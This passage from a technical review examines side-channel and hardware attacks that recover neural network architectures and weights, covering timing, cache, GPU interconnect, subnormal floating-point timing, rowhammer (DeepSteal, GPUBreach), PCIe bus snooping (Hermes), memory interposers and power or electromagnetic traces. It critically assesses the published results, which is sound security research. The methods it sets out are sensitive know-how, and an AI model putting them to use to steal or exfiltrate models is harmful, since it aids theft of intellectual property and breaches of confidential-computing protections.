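Total running time reveals much less than a cache trace, but it is easier to measure. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (Duddu, Samanta and colleagues, 2018) uses running time to estimate a network's number of layers. Layers run one after another, so networks with more layers generally take longer. Oliynyk and colleagues list this attack under software access, but it is designed for an ordinary customer who sends queries and times the replies.

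Duddu and colleagues timed 100 networks of different depths and sizes and fitted a statistical model that predicts a network's depth from its timing. They tested it on three small networks based on VGG, with 9, 11 and 13 layers. It predicted 8.8, 10.15 and 12.8, which they rounded up and counted as correct. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have given 10 layers for the second network. The model's typical error on the timing data was about two layers, so three correct answers are weak evidence of its accuracy.

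Width also affects running time. One version of VGG-16 took 0.86 seconds per run, while one version of VGG-19 took only 0.55 seconds, because VGG-16, though shallower, had more parameters.

Knowing the depth still makes it easier to find a substitute model. Duddu and colleagues ran an automated search that tried 50 designs of the estimated depth and trained each to imitate the target's answers. The best copies were 2.0, 3.6 and 4.9 percentage points less accurate than their targets, and the gap grew with the networks' depth. The attack recovered the depth and a rough imitation of the behaviour, but the copies' layers differed from the originals in size and order.

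These experiments ran on one machine, with a timer that ignored the activity of other programs. A remote customer's measurements would also include network delays. Duddu and colleagues describe a possible way to subtract these delays but did not test it. In 2020, Hong and colleagues judged that the attack needs more precise measurements than a cloud would allow.

### GPUs and the links between them

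Cache Telepathy targets CPUs because cloud services often ran trained networks on them at the time. Large language models need GPUs, often many at once. These models consist largely of matrix multiplications, so their computations could leak their dimensions in a similar way, but an attacker has to find a channel on the GPU that reveals them.

Attackers can exploit contention, in which two programs slow each other down by competing for the same hardware. Leaky DNN recovered details of a model's architecture by measuring delays as a GPU switched between programs. Mohammadi and colleagues describe Spy in the GPU-box, which used cache contention across several GPUs to infer information about a model running on a different GPU from the attacker's program.

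*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) attacks NVLink, the high-speed connection between Nvidia GPUs. The attacker and the target run on different GPUs but share a link. The attacker repeatedly sends a fixed amount of data across it and times each transfer. When the target is also sending data, the attacker's transfers take longer, so the attacker can infer from the timings how much traffic the target produces and when.

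Nvidia's performance counters provide a cleaner signal. These are running totals that programmers use to find out why their software is slow. Zhang and colleagues found that some NVLink counters include traffic from every program on the link, and that ordinary users could read them. Nvidia has released a driver update that can restrict access, but major cloud providers let customers install older drivers in their own virtual machines.

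The attack used these signals to identify which of 18 applications was running, including deep-learning models and scientific programs. It scored up to 97.8 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications. The attack chooses from a fixed list, as the decision trees in DeepRecon do, and does not reveal the layers of an unknown network or any weights.

The other tests in NVBleed targeted users' data. The attack identified which of 50 three-dimensional characters a user was rendering in Blender, with a score of up to 91.6 per cent. A similar attack scored over 88 per cent on Google's cloud when the attacker and the target were in separate virtual machines. The GPUs in these tests used the first two versions of NVLink, and Zhang and colleagues left the third version, found in Nvidia's A100, for future work.

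### Attacks that recover users' inputs

Many attacks on running models reveal the user's input rather than the model itself. In *Shape and Substance*, Hadad and Guri (2026) studied vision-language models that run on a user's own computer and answer questions about images. The attacker is another program on that computer, running without administrator rights.

Some of these models split an image into several pieces, with the number depending on its shape, and add a smaller copy of the whole image. A tall photograph might be split into two pieces and a square one into four, so the model would process three images for the tall photograph and five for the square one. In tests on an Intel processor, square images took about 2.3 times as long as tall or wide ones, and the attacker could tell the two groups apart every time from running time alone.

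Images of the same shape take similar times to process, so Hadad and Guri also used a performance counter that counts cache misses. Visually dense images such as X-rays caused more misses than pages of text. This method depends on settings that let ordinary programs read the counters, and it worked less well on an AMD processor with a cache about twice as large. Neither measurement reveals the model's architecture or weights.

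In earlier work, *Stealthy Inference Attack on DNN via Cache-based Side-Channel Attacks* uses the Flush+Reload cache attack to find the label a network assigns to an input. Mohammadi and colleagues also describe a timing attack on networks that skip multiplications by zero. The number of zeros depends on the input, so an attacker can infer the network's classification from the running time. Although this leak depends on the values in the computation, the attack used it to predict outputs, not to recover weights.

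## Whether software access can reach the weights

Cache attacks can measure a network's matrices without learning any of the numbers inside them. From results like these, Oliynyk and colleagues draw the rule that software access reveals only the architecture. The rule depends on three assumptions:

1. A program that shares a machine with the target model can observe only the model's cache use and timing.
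2. Cache use and timing show which operations the model performs, which memory addresses it uses and how long it takes, but not what the memory contains.
3. In ordinary inference (running a trained model on new inputs), the operations, addresses and times depend on the sizes of the layers and not on the weights.

If all three are true, the weights stay hidden. Published attacks have found exceptions to each, though mostly under narrow conditions.

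### Why matrix multiplication usually hides the weights

Some programs expose secret values through the cache. *I Know What You Said* (2025), a paper on cache attacks against language models, gives the example of AES, a standard cipher. Fast versions of AES look up precomputed results in tables, and the secret key affects which entries the program reads. An attacker who can tell which entries the program read can eventually work out the key.

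A program that multiplies matrices reads every weight, in an order that depends only on the matrix's dimensions. Changing a weight from 0.5 to −3 would not change its address or the instructions that process it. Language models also look up a table entry for each piece of text in a prompt, but the user's words select the entry, so the cache would reveal the prompt and not the weights.

In a TensorFlow test by Hong and colleagues, matrix multiplication ran the same lines of code whatever the weights, which supports this reasoning. However, the test recorded which code ran, not how long each instruction took, and some processors take longer to process certain numbers.

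### Multiplications that slow down for very small results

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating point, as a sign, a mantissa (the significant digits) and an exponent (the scale). In the common 32-bit format, normal numbers go down to about 1.18 × 10^−38. Smaller nonzero numbers are called subnormal, and many processors have no dedicated circuits for them. Gongye, Fei and Wahl (2020) found in *Reverse-Engineering Deep Neural Networks Using Floating-Point Timing Side-Channels* that an Intel desktop processor took 10 cycles for an ordinary multiplication and 124 when the result was subnormal.

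This delay can reveal a weight to an attacker who chooses the inputs. Suppose the weight is 0.01. An input of 2 × 10^−36 gives a product of 2 × 10^−38, which is normal and therefore fast. An input of 1 × 10^−36 gives 1 × 10^−38, which is subnormal and slow. The attacker keeps halving the gap between the two inputs to find the point where the delay begins, and then calculates

|w| ≈ 1.18 × 10^−38 / a

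where w is the weight and a is the input at that point. Here a is about 1.18 × 10^−36, which gives 0.01.

In practice the attacker times a whole layer. The attacker sets every input but one to zero, so each neuron has only one multiplication that can be slow. As the attacker lowers the remaining input, the layer's time rises by about 114 cycles whenever another neuron's product becomes subnormal. For a layer of 50 neurons, the attacker therefore learns the magnitudes of that input's 50 weights, but not their signs or which neuron each belongs to.

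Additions can also be slow when two tiny numbers almost cancel. The attacker makes two inputs non-zero and reverses the sign of one. If the layer's running time changes, the two weights being tested belong to the same neuron, and the direction of the change shows whether their signs match. The network's outputs then reveal the actual signs and the biases, because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. After recovering one layer, the attacker can choose inputs that control what the next layer receives.

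Gongye and colleagues tested the attack on a network that classifies handwritten digits, with two layers of 50 neurons and about 42,000 parameters. The attack took less than an hour. At the finest precision they tried, the recovered first-layer parameters were 99.9 per cent accurate on average, and the copy classified 96.04 per cent of test images correctly, the same as the original. Unlike a query attack, this method can distinguish a network from a rescaled version, because the delay depends on the weight itself.

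The experiment disproves the assumption that running time never depends on the weights, but it is weaker evidence about what software access allows. The attacker must know the architecture, see the outputs and be able to submit any number as an input. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would not take a pixel value of 10^−36. The attacker must also time each layer precisely. Gongye and colleagues suggest getting these times from cache activity or a power trace, but they measured cycle counts on their own workstation. The cache attack by Yan and colleagues took a reading every 2,000 cycles, which is too coarse to detect a single 114-cycle delay without averaging over many runs.

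Software can also close this channel by treating subnormal numbers as zero, though this reduces accuracy somewhat. Newer hardware may not have the problem. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the matrix unit in recent Intel server processors is free of it.

On very simple chips, ordinary numbers leak as well. *Leaky Nets* (2021) found that multiplication time on the ATmega328P, a small processor found on Arduino boards, depends on the mantissas of both numbers. The times measured over a range of inputs form a pattern unique to each weight's mantissa. Such a chip normally runs one program inside one device, so the likely attacker is someone holding the device, not another customer on a shared server.

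### Zeros that shorten the running time

AMX, the matrix unit that Dizani and colleagues examined, has a different leak. It runs faster when the numbers it multiplies include zeros, apparently because it skips some of the work. A program with 1,000 matrix multiplications took an average of 54,005 cycles with no zeros, 45,953 when half the values were zero and 38,747 when all were zero.

The attacker is an ordinary user's program on the same server. It sends inputs to the model and times the replies, and needs neither a shared cache nor the model's answers. A non-zero input makes the run slightly longer than a zero input does, but only if the matching weight is not zero. The attacker sends random patterns of zero and non-zero inputs, each followed by its reverse, and notes which took longer. Non-zero inputs matched to non-zero weights appear more often in the slower patterns, so a running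 score for each position eventually separates the zero weights from the rest.

The attack found every zero among 64 weights in 50 minutes, and its success rate was 60 per cent after five minutes. Software alone can therefore leak information about weights, but very slowly. At the same rate, checking VGG-16's 138 million parameters would take about 200 years, and the attacker would still not know the values of the nonzero weights. The test network had only one layer, and the timing difference was clearly measurable only when the matrix unit had been idle between multiplications, which may seldom happen on a busy server.

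Other hardware has the same weakness. *FeatureBleed* (2026) confirmed that AMX runs faster with more zeros and reproduced its attack on Nvidia's A100 GPU. The timing exposed private attributes of the data that the model was processing, not the model's weights. ReLU produces many zeros during a run, and their number depends on the input, so an attacker who wants the weights has to separate the effect of these zeros from the effect of zeros in the weights.

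### Reading data as it leaves the cache

A cache attack normally shows that the target used an address, but not what was stored there. *CacheOut* (2020) recovered the stored data on Intel processors by exploiting a flaw that lets a program read data as the cache evicts it. In one demonstration, the attack stole the weights of a network built with FANN, a small open-source library.

The flaw leaks much unrelated data, so the attacker needs a way to find the weights. In *CacheOut*, the attacker can choose which part of a memory page to leak, and works out in advance where the FANN library keeps its weights. Without this control, the attacker could not have matched the recovered numbers to their places in the network. The researchers corrected many of the remaining errors by using FANN's storage format and the fact that weights tend to be small, which raised the accuracy of the recovery to 96.1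 per cent.

The attack needed no probe or special equipment, so it is a counterexample to the rule that software access reveals only a model's architecture. However, it depends on a defect in particular processors and works only until the manufacturer fixes it.

### Inferring weights from neighbouring memory

*DeepSteal* obtains weights from main memory without reading the target's data. A memory chip stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and rowhammer flips bits by draining charge from cells in a neighbouring row. Only about 0.017 per cent of the cells in the memory that the researchers tested were weak enough for this to happen.

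Whether a weak cell flips depends on the bits directly above and below it. Suppose a weak cell in the attacker's own memory holds a 0. The cell below it, also the attacker's, holds a 1, and the cell above it holds an unknown bit from one of the target's weights. If the unknown bit is 1, the weak cell has a 1 on both sides and flips; otherwise it stays 0. By checking their own memory for flips, the attacker learns the target's bit without reading or changing it. The earlier RAMBleed attack used the same effect to steal cryptographic keys, but it needed two copies of the secret in memory, while *DeepSteal* needs one.

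The attacker runs an unprivileged program on the same machine as the model and already knows the model's architecture, perhaps from another side channel. They cannot see the model's outputs, but they have up to 10 per cent of the labelled training data. The experiments used about 8 per cent, or 4,096 images for the CIFAR-10 dataset.

The main test used ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights, each stored in eight bits. After 4,000 rounds, the attack had recovered the first bit of more than 90 per cent of the weights and all eight bits of 55 to 63 per cent. The first bit matters most because it gives the sign. Each further bit halves the range of possible values, provided the attacker also has the bits before it.

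The attacker then trains a substitute network to fill in what is missing. Weights with all eight bits known stay fixed. For those known in part, training minimises

error on the training images + λ × (distance of the weights from the midpoints of their ranges)

where λ sets how strongly the leaked bits constrain the result. The table shows how the substitute improved as the attack went on, using only the first bit of each weight. The last column gives the target's accuracy on images that the attacker doctored with the help of the substitute, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

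| Information about ResNet-18's weights | Attack time | Substitute's accuracy | Fidelity | Target's accuracy on doctored images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (architecture only) | – | 72.7% | 73.6% | 62.6% |
| 1,500 rounds | 3.9 days | 77.0% | 78.2% | 54.8% |
| 3,000 rounds | 7.8 days | 85.4% | 87.0% | 12.5% |
| 4,000 rounds | 10.4 days | 88.7% | 90.6% | 2.2% |
| Complete (the target itself) | – | 93.2% | 100% | 0% |

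The paper's headline claim, an accuracy above 90 per cent on CIFAR-10, comes from a separate comparison with other methods, in which the substitutes reached 90.02 per cent for ResNet-18 and 90.35 per cent for the larger WideResNet-28. Results were weaker on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories, the substitute reached 59.8 per cent, compared with 69.7 per cent for the target and 32.8 per cent when only the architecture was known.

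The stolen bits were most useful for fooling the target. The substitute's accuracy rose by 16 percentage points during the attack, while the target's accuracy on doctored images fell by 60 points. The attack ran on one desktop machine with DDR3, an older type of memory. An attacker would need to share a machine with the model for more than a week.

Oliynyk and colleagues list *DeepSteal* under hardware access because the leak is physical, but they count cache attacks as software access even though a cache is also a physical component. *AIRAVATA* (Duddu and Rao, 2019), a framework for estimating the amount of information that extraction attacks obtain, instead puts cache attacks among those that need hardware access. Either rule can work if it is applied to every attack.

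### Whether a memory breach is a side channel

A more recent attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), copied a language model's weights directly in about a minute and a half. It used rowhammer to give an unprivileged program on a shared Nvidia GPU access to all of the GPU's memory. The attack requires the memory's error correction to be off, which was the default for that type of card at two cloud providers.

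In *GPUBreach*, the attacker changes the tables that control which memory a program may use, then reads the weights directly instead of inferring them from a trace. Lin and colleagues call this privilege escalation. They use a timing side channel to prepare the attack, but not to obtain the weights. Rakin and colleagues make a similar distinction in *DeepSteal*, calling the unencrypted bus traffic in *Hermes Attack* an "overt channel" because the attacker reads the data itself.

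*DeepSteal* is harder to classify. Its attacker infers each bit from an effect elsewhere, as in a typical side channel, but has to cause that effect, which reflects stored data rather than a computation in progress. Horváth and colleagues would exclude it because they count only passive observation, while Mohammadi and colleagues accept active interference. *CacheOut* is closer to a breach because it recovers the stored values themselves.

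A narrow definition of "side channel" can therefore keep a rule about side channels true, but not a rule about software access, because another program on the same machine can steal the weights whatever the attack is called.

### A working copy without the original weights

An attacker who recovers only the architecture can still train a useful model. Duddu and Rao describe a two-step extraction in which the attacker infers the architecture, for instance from a side channel, and then trains a network of that design to imitate the target's answers to queries.

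Training a new model with the recovered architecture will almost never reproduce the original weights. Training usually starts from random numbers and takes examples in random order, so two runs with the same architecture and data give different weights. Duddu and Rao cite this randomness as one reason why even perfect knowledge of the architecture is not enough to reproduce the exact model. Queries cannot fully correct the difference, because rescaled versions of a ReLU network give identical answers.

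The copy can nevertheless behave very much like the target. *DeepSteal* reports 93.2 per cent accuracy and 93.9 per cent fidelity for a WideResNet-28 copy trained with MixMatch, a method that learns from both labelled and unlabelled images. The copy made with stolen weight bits reached 90.35 and 91.82 per cent. The MixMatch copy came from a query attack, whereas *DeepSteal* assumes that the attacker can't see the target's outputs. Still, an attacker who can send queries and collect plenty of images may gain little accuracy from stealing weights.

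Knowing a model's architecture can sometimes also give an attacker some of its weights. Many owners start from a public network and retrain only its last few layers. An attacker who identifies the public network can download its weights and then needs to recover only the retrained layers. Hong and colleagues used DeepRecon to identify the original network in an attack on a model adapted from it.

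### What remains of the claim

The rule does not hold for every attack that runs code, but it holds better for cache and timing attacks on networks whose software does the same work whatever the weights are. Programs and chips that skip zeros or slow down for subnormal numbers don't meet this condition. Timing depends on both the processor and the code, so an owner has to check each combination. The machine must also prevent programs from learning the contents of each other's memory and from reading physical signals such as power use.

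The strongest defensible claim is that an attacker who observes only cache use and timing cannot recover a network's exact weights if those weights do not affect which operations the network performs, which memory addresses it accesses or how long it runs.

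## Hardware access: watching memory and bus traffic

In a cache or timing attack, the attacker infers a model's memory accesses from their effect on another program. An attacker who can open the machine and connect equipment to its wiring can record the accesses directly. Attackers usually monitor the PCIe bus or the memory bus, which connects a processor to its memory chips.

A recording of the memory bus shows the address and time of every access, and whether it was a read or a write. Encryption leaves all this visible, because a memory chip still needs an address for every read and write. Without encryption, the recording also contains the data, which may include a model's weights.

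### Finding layers in encrypted traffic

In *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-channel Information Leaks*, Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) attacked an accelerator, a chip built to run neural networks. It stores weights and intermediate results in separate memory chips. The attacker can send images to the accelerator and read its outputs, but cannot see inside it or decrypt its memory.

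The accelerator only reads the weights, but it writes each layer's output and then reads it back as the next layer's input. A read from an address that the accelerator has just written therefore marks the start of a new layer. If a much later layer reads the same output again, the network has a shortcut connection. The attacker counts the addresses in each region to find the size of a layer's input, output and weights.

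These sizes limit the possible dimensions. Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, restate the attack as a set of equations, including:

output size = w² × d

number of weights = f² × c × d

Here w is the width of the output, d is its depth (the number of filters), f is the width of each filter and c is the depth of the input. Another equation relates the output width to the input width, filter width, stride, padding and pooling.

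In AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, the second layer has an input of depth 96, an output of 43,264 numbers and 614,400 weights. Two sets of whole-number dimensions fit these figures: 256 filters of 5×5 with an output 13 wide, or 64 filters of 10×10 with an output 26 wide. The first layer also has two possible forms and the fifth has six, while the third and fourth follow from the others, so there are 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 candidate structures for the network.

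The attacker can also compare running times, but this helps little with AlexNet's second layer, because its two possible forms differ by only about 8 per cent in the number of multiplications.

Hua and colleagues trained all 24 candidates, which classified between 46.5 and 58.8 per cent of test images correctly. The real AlexNet scored 57.3 per cent, and three other candidates did slightly better. The last step in the version by Liu and colleagues is to keep the most accurate candidate. Here, that would give the attacker a good network but the wrong architecture.

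SqueezeNet, a more complicated network, has eight modules that each contain several layers. If every module could be different, so many combinations would fit the trace that training them all would take too much computation. But designers usually repeat one module, and if the attacker assumes this, only nine candidates remain.

More layers do not necessarily mean more candidates. When Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on four small networks, it left four candidates for a four-layer network, one for a seven-layer network and eight for an eight-layer network. A later attack, described in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023), fully recovered the structure of well-known networks from the memory traffic of accelerators designed to maximize data reuse.

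### Weights recovered as ratios

The same kind of recording can reveal something about the weights if the accelerator skips zeros. ReLU produces many zeros, and some accelerators save time by not writing them to memory, so the number of writes depends on the computed values.

In simplified form, the attacker sends an image that is blank except for one pixel of brightness x. A filter with weight w on that pixel and bias b produces wx + b, and the accelerator writes the result only if it is positive. The attacker adjusts x, halving the gap each time, to find where the writes start or stop. At that point

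wx + b = 0, so w / b = −1 / x

If the change comes at x = 0.2, the weight is −5 times the bias, so the weight could be 0.5 with a bias of −0.1, or 5 with a bias of −1. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights and one bias. Measuring the ratio of each weight to the bias leaves only the filter's overall scale unknown.

Query attacks on ReLU networks leave the same uncertainty. It remains here because the attacker learns only whether a result was positive, and rescaling doesn't change that. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the recovered ratios as remarkably precise but give no error figure.

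*CSI Neural Network* (2018), which introduced the CSI NN attack, raises two objections to this experiment. First, the experiment recorded memory traffic through a hardware Trojan, a spying circuit deliberately added to the system, so it did not show that an outsider could obtain the same recording. Second, the attack on the weights depends on zero skipping, a special design choice. On an accelerator that writes every output, the attacker would still get the architecture but not the ratios.

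### Recognising layers on a GPU

A network's structure is harder to infer from a GPU's memory traffic than from a simple accelerator's. A framework such as PyTorch breaks each layer into separate GPU routines, sometimes more than ten for one convolution, and a typical network runs between 65 and 1,500 of them. The GPU's cache also handles some memory accesses, so they never reach the bus. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) presented a way around both problems in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, and later named it DeepSniffer.

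An attacker monitoring the PCIe bus can see when each routine starts and ends and how much data the computer copies to the GPU. On the GPU's memory bus, the attacker can see the addresses the GPU reads and writes. From these, the attacker works out how long each routine ran, how much it read and wrote, and how far back in the sequence its input was produced. Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot read the data itself.

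An attacker using these measurements alone misidentifies about 30 per cent of the routines, because several types of layer look alike. The order of the layers helps, since network designers follow habits. They often put a ReLU straight after a convolution, for example, but seldom a fully connected layer. Speech-recognition software similarly picks the word that best fits the sentence, so Hu and colleagues adapted a speech-recognition model. They trained it on randomly generated networks, so the target doesn't have to belong to a known family.

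They scored each result by the number of layers that would have to be inserted, deleted or changed to correct it.

| Network | Errors per 100 layers |
|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1.7 |
| VGG-16 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8 |
| Inception | 11.7 |
| NASNet (large) | 13.2 |

The order of the layers mattered most for complicated networks. On networks with branches and shortcuts, a version that judged each layer separately made about 50 errors per 100 layers, compared with 10.4 for the full method. In ResNet-34, the example Hu and colleagues give in detail, the errors were mostly extra ReLUs.

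The attacker then works out how the layers connect by looking for reads that follow writes, as on the accelerator. To estimate layer sizes, the attacker starts with the ReLU layers, because more than 98 per cent of their reads miss the cache and so appear on the bus. The attacker uses these sizes to work out those of the neighbouring layers. The estimates were up to 98 per cent accurate for most layer types but less accurate for fully connected ones.

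Hu and colleagues collected this information with Nvidia's profiling software instead of connecting a probe to the bus, so they tested the analysis but not the recording. A real probe might miss accesses or record them inaccurately. Adding 30 per cent random noise to the measured volumes raised the average error from about 8 to 16 per 100 layers, which suggests that the method can tolerate an imperfect recording. *Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction* (2022), a later attack on GPUs that share one memory space with the main processor, also used Nvidia's counters in place of a probe.

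Although the recovered architectures were imperfect, doctored images made using them fooled the target 75.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 to 25.5 per cent for images made without knowledge of the architecture.

### Copying weights from the PCIe bus

In the Hermes attack, Zhu and colleagues physically recorded the traffic between a computer and its GPU with a commercial PCIe analyser. Data on that link was unencrypted at the time. Their assumed attacker was a customer who hosts a licensed model and wants to stop paying the fee. Disk encryption and a trusted execution environment on the main processor don't stop this attack, because neither protects the model on its way to the GPU.

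The traffic includes the weights, the code for the GPU's routines and the commands that run them, but only 1 to 2 per cent of it is useful to an attacker. Running a small digit-recognition network on one image produced over a million data packets, of which about 20,000 were useful. The packets also arrive out of order, in formats that Nvidia had not published.

Zhu and colleagues first ran models they already knew, to learn which routine belongs to each type of layer and where the layer's settings appear in a command. They then recorded an unknown model as it processed a single image. The routines identify the layers, and the memory addresses in the commands show where each layer's output goes and which block of weights the layer uses.

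They tested three networks on three GPUs. The copies had the same accuracy as the originals every time.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy of original | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recogniser | 544,522 | 98.25% | 98.25% |
| VGG-16 (small-image version) | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 93.59% |
| ResNet-20 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 91.45% |

The attacker copied the weights from the bus instead of estimating them, which makes an exact match much more plausible, although equal accuracy alone doesn't prove one. The copies lacked dropout layers, which switch off some neurons at random during training and do nothing afterwards. Analysing each recording took between 5 and 17 minutes.

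Zhu and colleagues recovered structural hyperparameters, such as filter size and stride. They confirm that the attack cannot recover training settings such as the learning rate.

The main practical limit was how much traffic the analyser could store, which was four gigabytes in each direction. Loading and running the full version of VGG-16, which occupies about 500 megabytes, generated slightly more than that. Other analysers had up to 64 gigabytes of memory in total. A language model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes before any overhead, so an attacker would have to record it in parts. Zhu and colleagues suggested a way to do this but did not test it.

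### What the "overt channel" objection changes

The survey by Oliynyk and colleagues gives Hermes its highest rating, but *DeepSteal* fairly objects that the attack reads an "overt channel", which traffic encryption can mitigate.

Hermes still shows that an attacker with hardware access obtained the weights, but it is much weaker evidence about side channels. Without it, the survey's table lists no attack that fully recovers a neural network's parameters by observation alone.

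Encryption would also make the architecture harder to recover exactly, because it would hide the code that the Hermes attacker uses to identify layers and the commands that reveal filter sizes. The attacker would have to rely on sizes, addresses and timing instead, as Hua et al. and Hu et al. did, and accept a shortlist of possible architectures or some errors.

DeepSniffer's mark is also doubtful. The survey rates it a full success at recovering architecture, while Zhu and colleagues class it as partial in their comparison. Partial is the better description, because DeepSniffer makes up to 13 errors per 100 layers.

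### Encrypted links and memory interposers

Nvidia has since closed the gap that Hermes exploited, at least for customers who turn on its confidential computing mode. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the H100 and H200 encrypt traffic between the GPU and the main processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer systems that also encrypt the NVLink connections carrying weights between GPUs. Nvidia's threat model, as described in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), includes attackers with the access Hermes used, who monitor and manipulate traffic between the processor and GPU.

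The protection relies on attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed report showing that it is genuine and correctly configured. A model's owner can check this report before sending any weights. If attackers steal the signing key, they can produce a valid report for a machine that has no protection.

Researchers obtained such keys in 2025 with interposers, devices placed between a processor and its memory to record or alter the signals. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4 memory. Weeks later, *TEE.fail* extended the approach to DDR5, the newer standard, using equipment that cost less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025).

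These attacks exploit the way servers encrypt their memory. If the same data always produces the same encrypted pattern at a given address, an observer can see when a value repeats. According to Intel (2025), the researchers built a dictionary that matches encrypted patterns to the original data, which works where the data can take only a few values. For example, if a memory location only ever holds one of four numbers, an attacker who has matched each pattern to its number can then read that location without the encryption key.

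Battering RAM is a more active attack that makes two addresses refer to the same piece of memory while the machine is running. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that this evades the machine's startup check for such duplicates.

A dictionary is poorly suited to reading weights because memory encryption typically works on 16-byte blocks, and a block of sixteen 8-bit weights has 2^128 possible values, too many to list. The threat to models comes instead from the stolen attestation keys. TEE.fail used these keys to run AI workloads outside the protected environment while still passing Nvidia's checks. An owner who trusted those checks would send the model to a machine whose operator could read it.

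AMD and Intel both treat physical attacks as out of scope rather than as flaws to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the attack compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data, but states that the company plans no mitigation for this reason. Confidential computing therefore protects a model from other customers and from much of the provider's software, but the model's owner still has to trust the people who can open the server.

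An attacker may not need to open the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. Even when attestation and encryption work as intended, someone with a probe could look for the reads and writes that separate one layer of the model from the next.

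## Recovering the architecture from power and electromagnetic signals

A chip's power use varies with its work because transistors draw extra current when they switch. Encryption can hide the data that travels between a processor and its memory, but it doesn't hide these variations in power. Changing currents also produce magnetic fields, so an antenna or coil near the chip can pick up much the same information without touching the circuit.

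These variations can reveal a network's architecture because each layer repeats one kind of operation many times. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, a convolutional layer produces a regular pattern of peaks, ReLU produces sharp spikes, and softmax, which turns a network's final outputs into probabilities, produces a smooth curve. A layer's running time roughly indicates its size.

### From a trace to a design

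Horváth and colleagues' review breaks the recovery of an architecture into steps. The attacker usually starts with simple power analysis, which means reading one or a few traces directly, and looks for the points where the pattern changes, identifies the type of layer between them and counts the layers. The attacker can also distinguish activation functions. ReLU and softmax take different lengths of time, while the S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh take similar times but use power differently. In a fully connected layer, the duration also indicates the number of neurons, although noise can hide a difference of one.

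Reading the architecture directly from a power or electromagnetic trace works best on simple processors. GPUs and FPGAs perform many operations at once, so an attacker often can't simply count the layers in the trace.

The attacker then compares the trace with common designs, in which most filters are 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 or 7×7 and most strides are 1 or 2. The attacker can record traces of known networks on an identical device and train a classifier on them to recognise the settings in the target's trace. Some attacks use the classifier to pick the whole network from a list instead of reading the trace directly.

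The attacker then works out the remaining values from constraints, such as that one layer's output must fit the next layer's input. If several sets of values satisfy the constraints, the attacker can assume some of the values or search for the set closest to the first estimates.

### Different filters with the same workload

Horváth and colleagues use two formulas to show why a trace can be ambiguous. For one filter on a greyscale image without padding, they are

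C = ((i_w − k_w + 1) / s) × ((i_h − k_h + 1) / s)

M = k_h × k_w × C

i_w and i_h are the image's width and height, k_w and k_h are the filter's, and s is the stride. C is the number of convolutions (positions at which the layer applies the filter), and M is the number of multiplications.

On a 28×28 image with a stride of 1, a filter 3 high and 4 wide fits in 25 positions across and 26 down, so C = 650. Each position needs 12 multiplications, so M = 7,800. A filter 4 high and 3 wide fits in 26 positions across and 25 down, which gives the same C and M. An attacker who could measure only the amount of computation could not tell the two filters apart.

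A trace depends on more than the amount of computation. Horváth and colleagues ran both filters on an FPGA and found that the averaged electromagnetic traces differed enough to tell the filters apart, probably because the chip reads the image in a different order for each shape.

Every architecture attack in the review assumes square filters. To test that assumption, Horváth and colleagues compared a 1×4 filter with a 2×2 filter on a 224×224 image. By their formulas, the two need 198,016 and 198,916 multiplications, a difference of less than half a per cent, and the traces look almost identical. An attacker who allows only square filters would mistake the 1×4 filter for a 2×2 one, get the wrong dimensions for the layer's output, and fail to recover the architecture. The traces did differ slightly in duration, so an attacker with reference recordings of both shapes could avoid the mistake,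 but would have to record more candidates.

### A magnetic sensor on a GPU's power cable

Although a GPU does many calculations in parallel, it normally finishes one step of a network, such as a convolution or an activation function, before starting the next, and it idles briefly in between. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, detected these pauses with a $3 magnetic sensor placed a few millimetres from the GPU's power cable. The signal dropped sharply at each pause. Between pauses, it depended on the type and size of the operation, not on the numbers involved, so it could reveal the architecture but not the weights.

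The attacker needs to record only one run, but that run must process enough data at once to keep the GPU busy. For networks designed for ImageNet, that meant a batch of roughly 64 to 96 images. The attacker must also know the input dimensions.

Maia and colleagues trained a neural network to label each moment of a recording with the step that produced it, using signals from 500 networks, some well known and others randomly generated. On an Nvidia Titan V, it labelled 96.8 per cent of samples correctly. This figure makes the method look better than it is, because about three quarters of the samples came from convolutions, which take the longest and are the easiest to recognise. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false identifications, convolutions scored 0.99, sigmoid 0.59 and average pooling 0.50.

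The attack recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks. Over all 64, it averaged about 12 errors per 100 steps.

A second set of neural networks estimated the settings of each layer, and was right 96 to 97 per cent of the time for convolutional layers. In a deep network, even this error rate leaves some layers that don't fit together. Maia and colleagues therefore adjusted all the estimates at once, choosing the whole numbers x that minimise

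Σ (x_i − x_i*)²

where x_i* is the first estimate of setting i. The chosen values must satisfy several rules. Each layer's output must fit the next layer's input, filter widths must be odd, and in the usual case

output width = (input width + 2 × padding − filter width) / stride + 1

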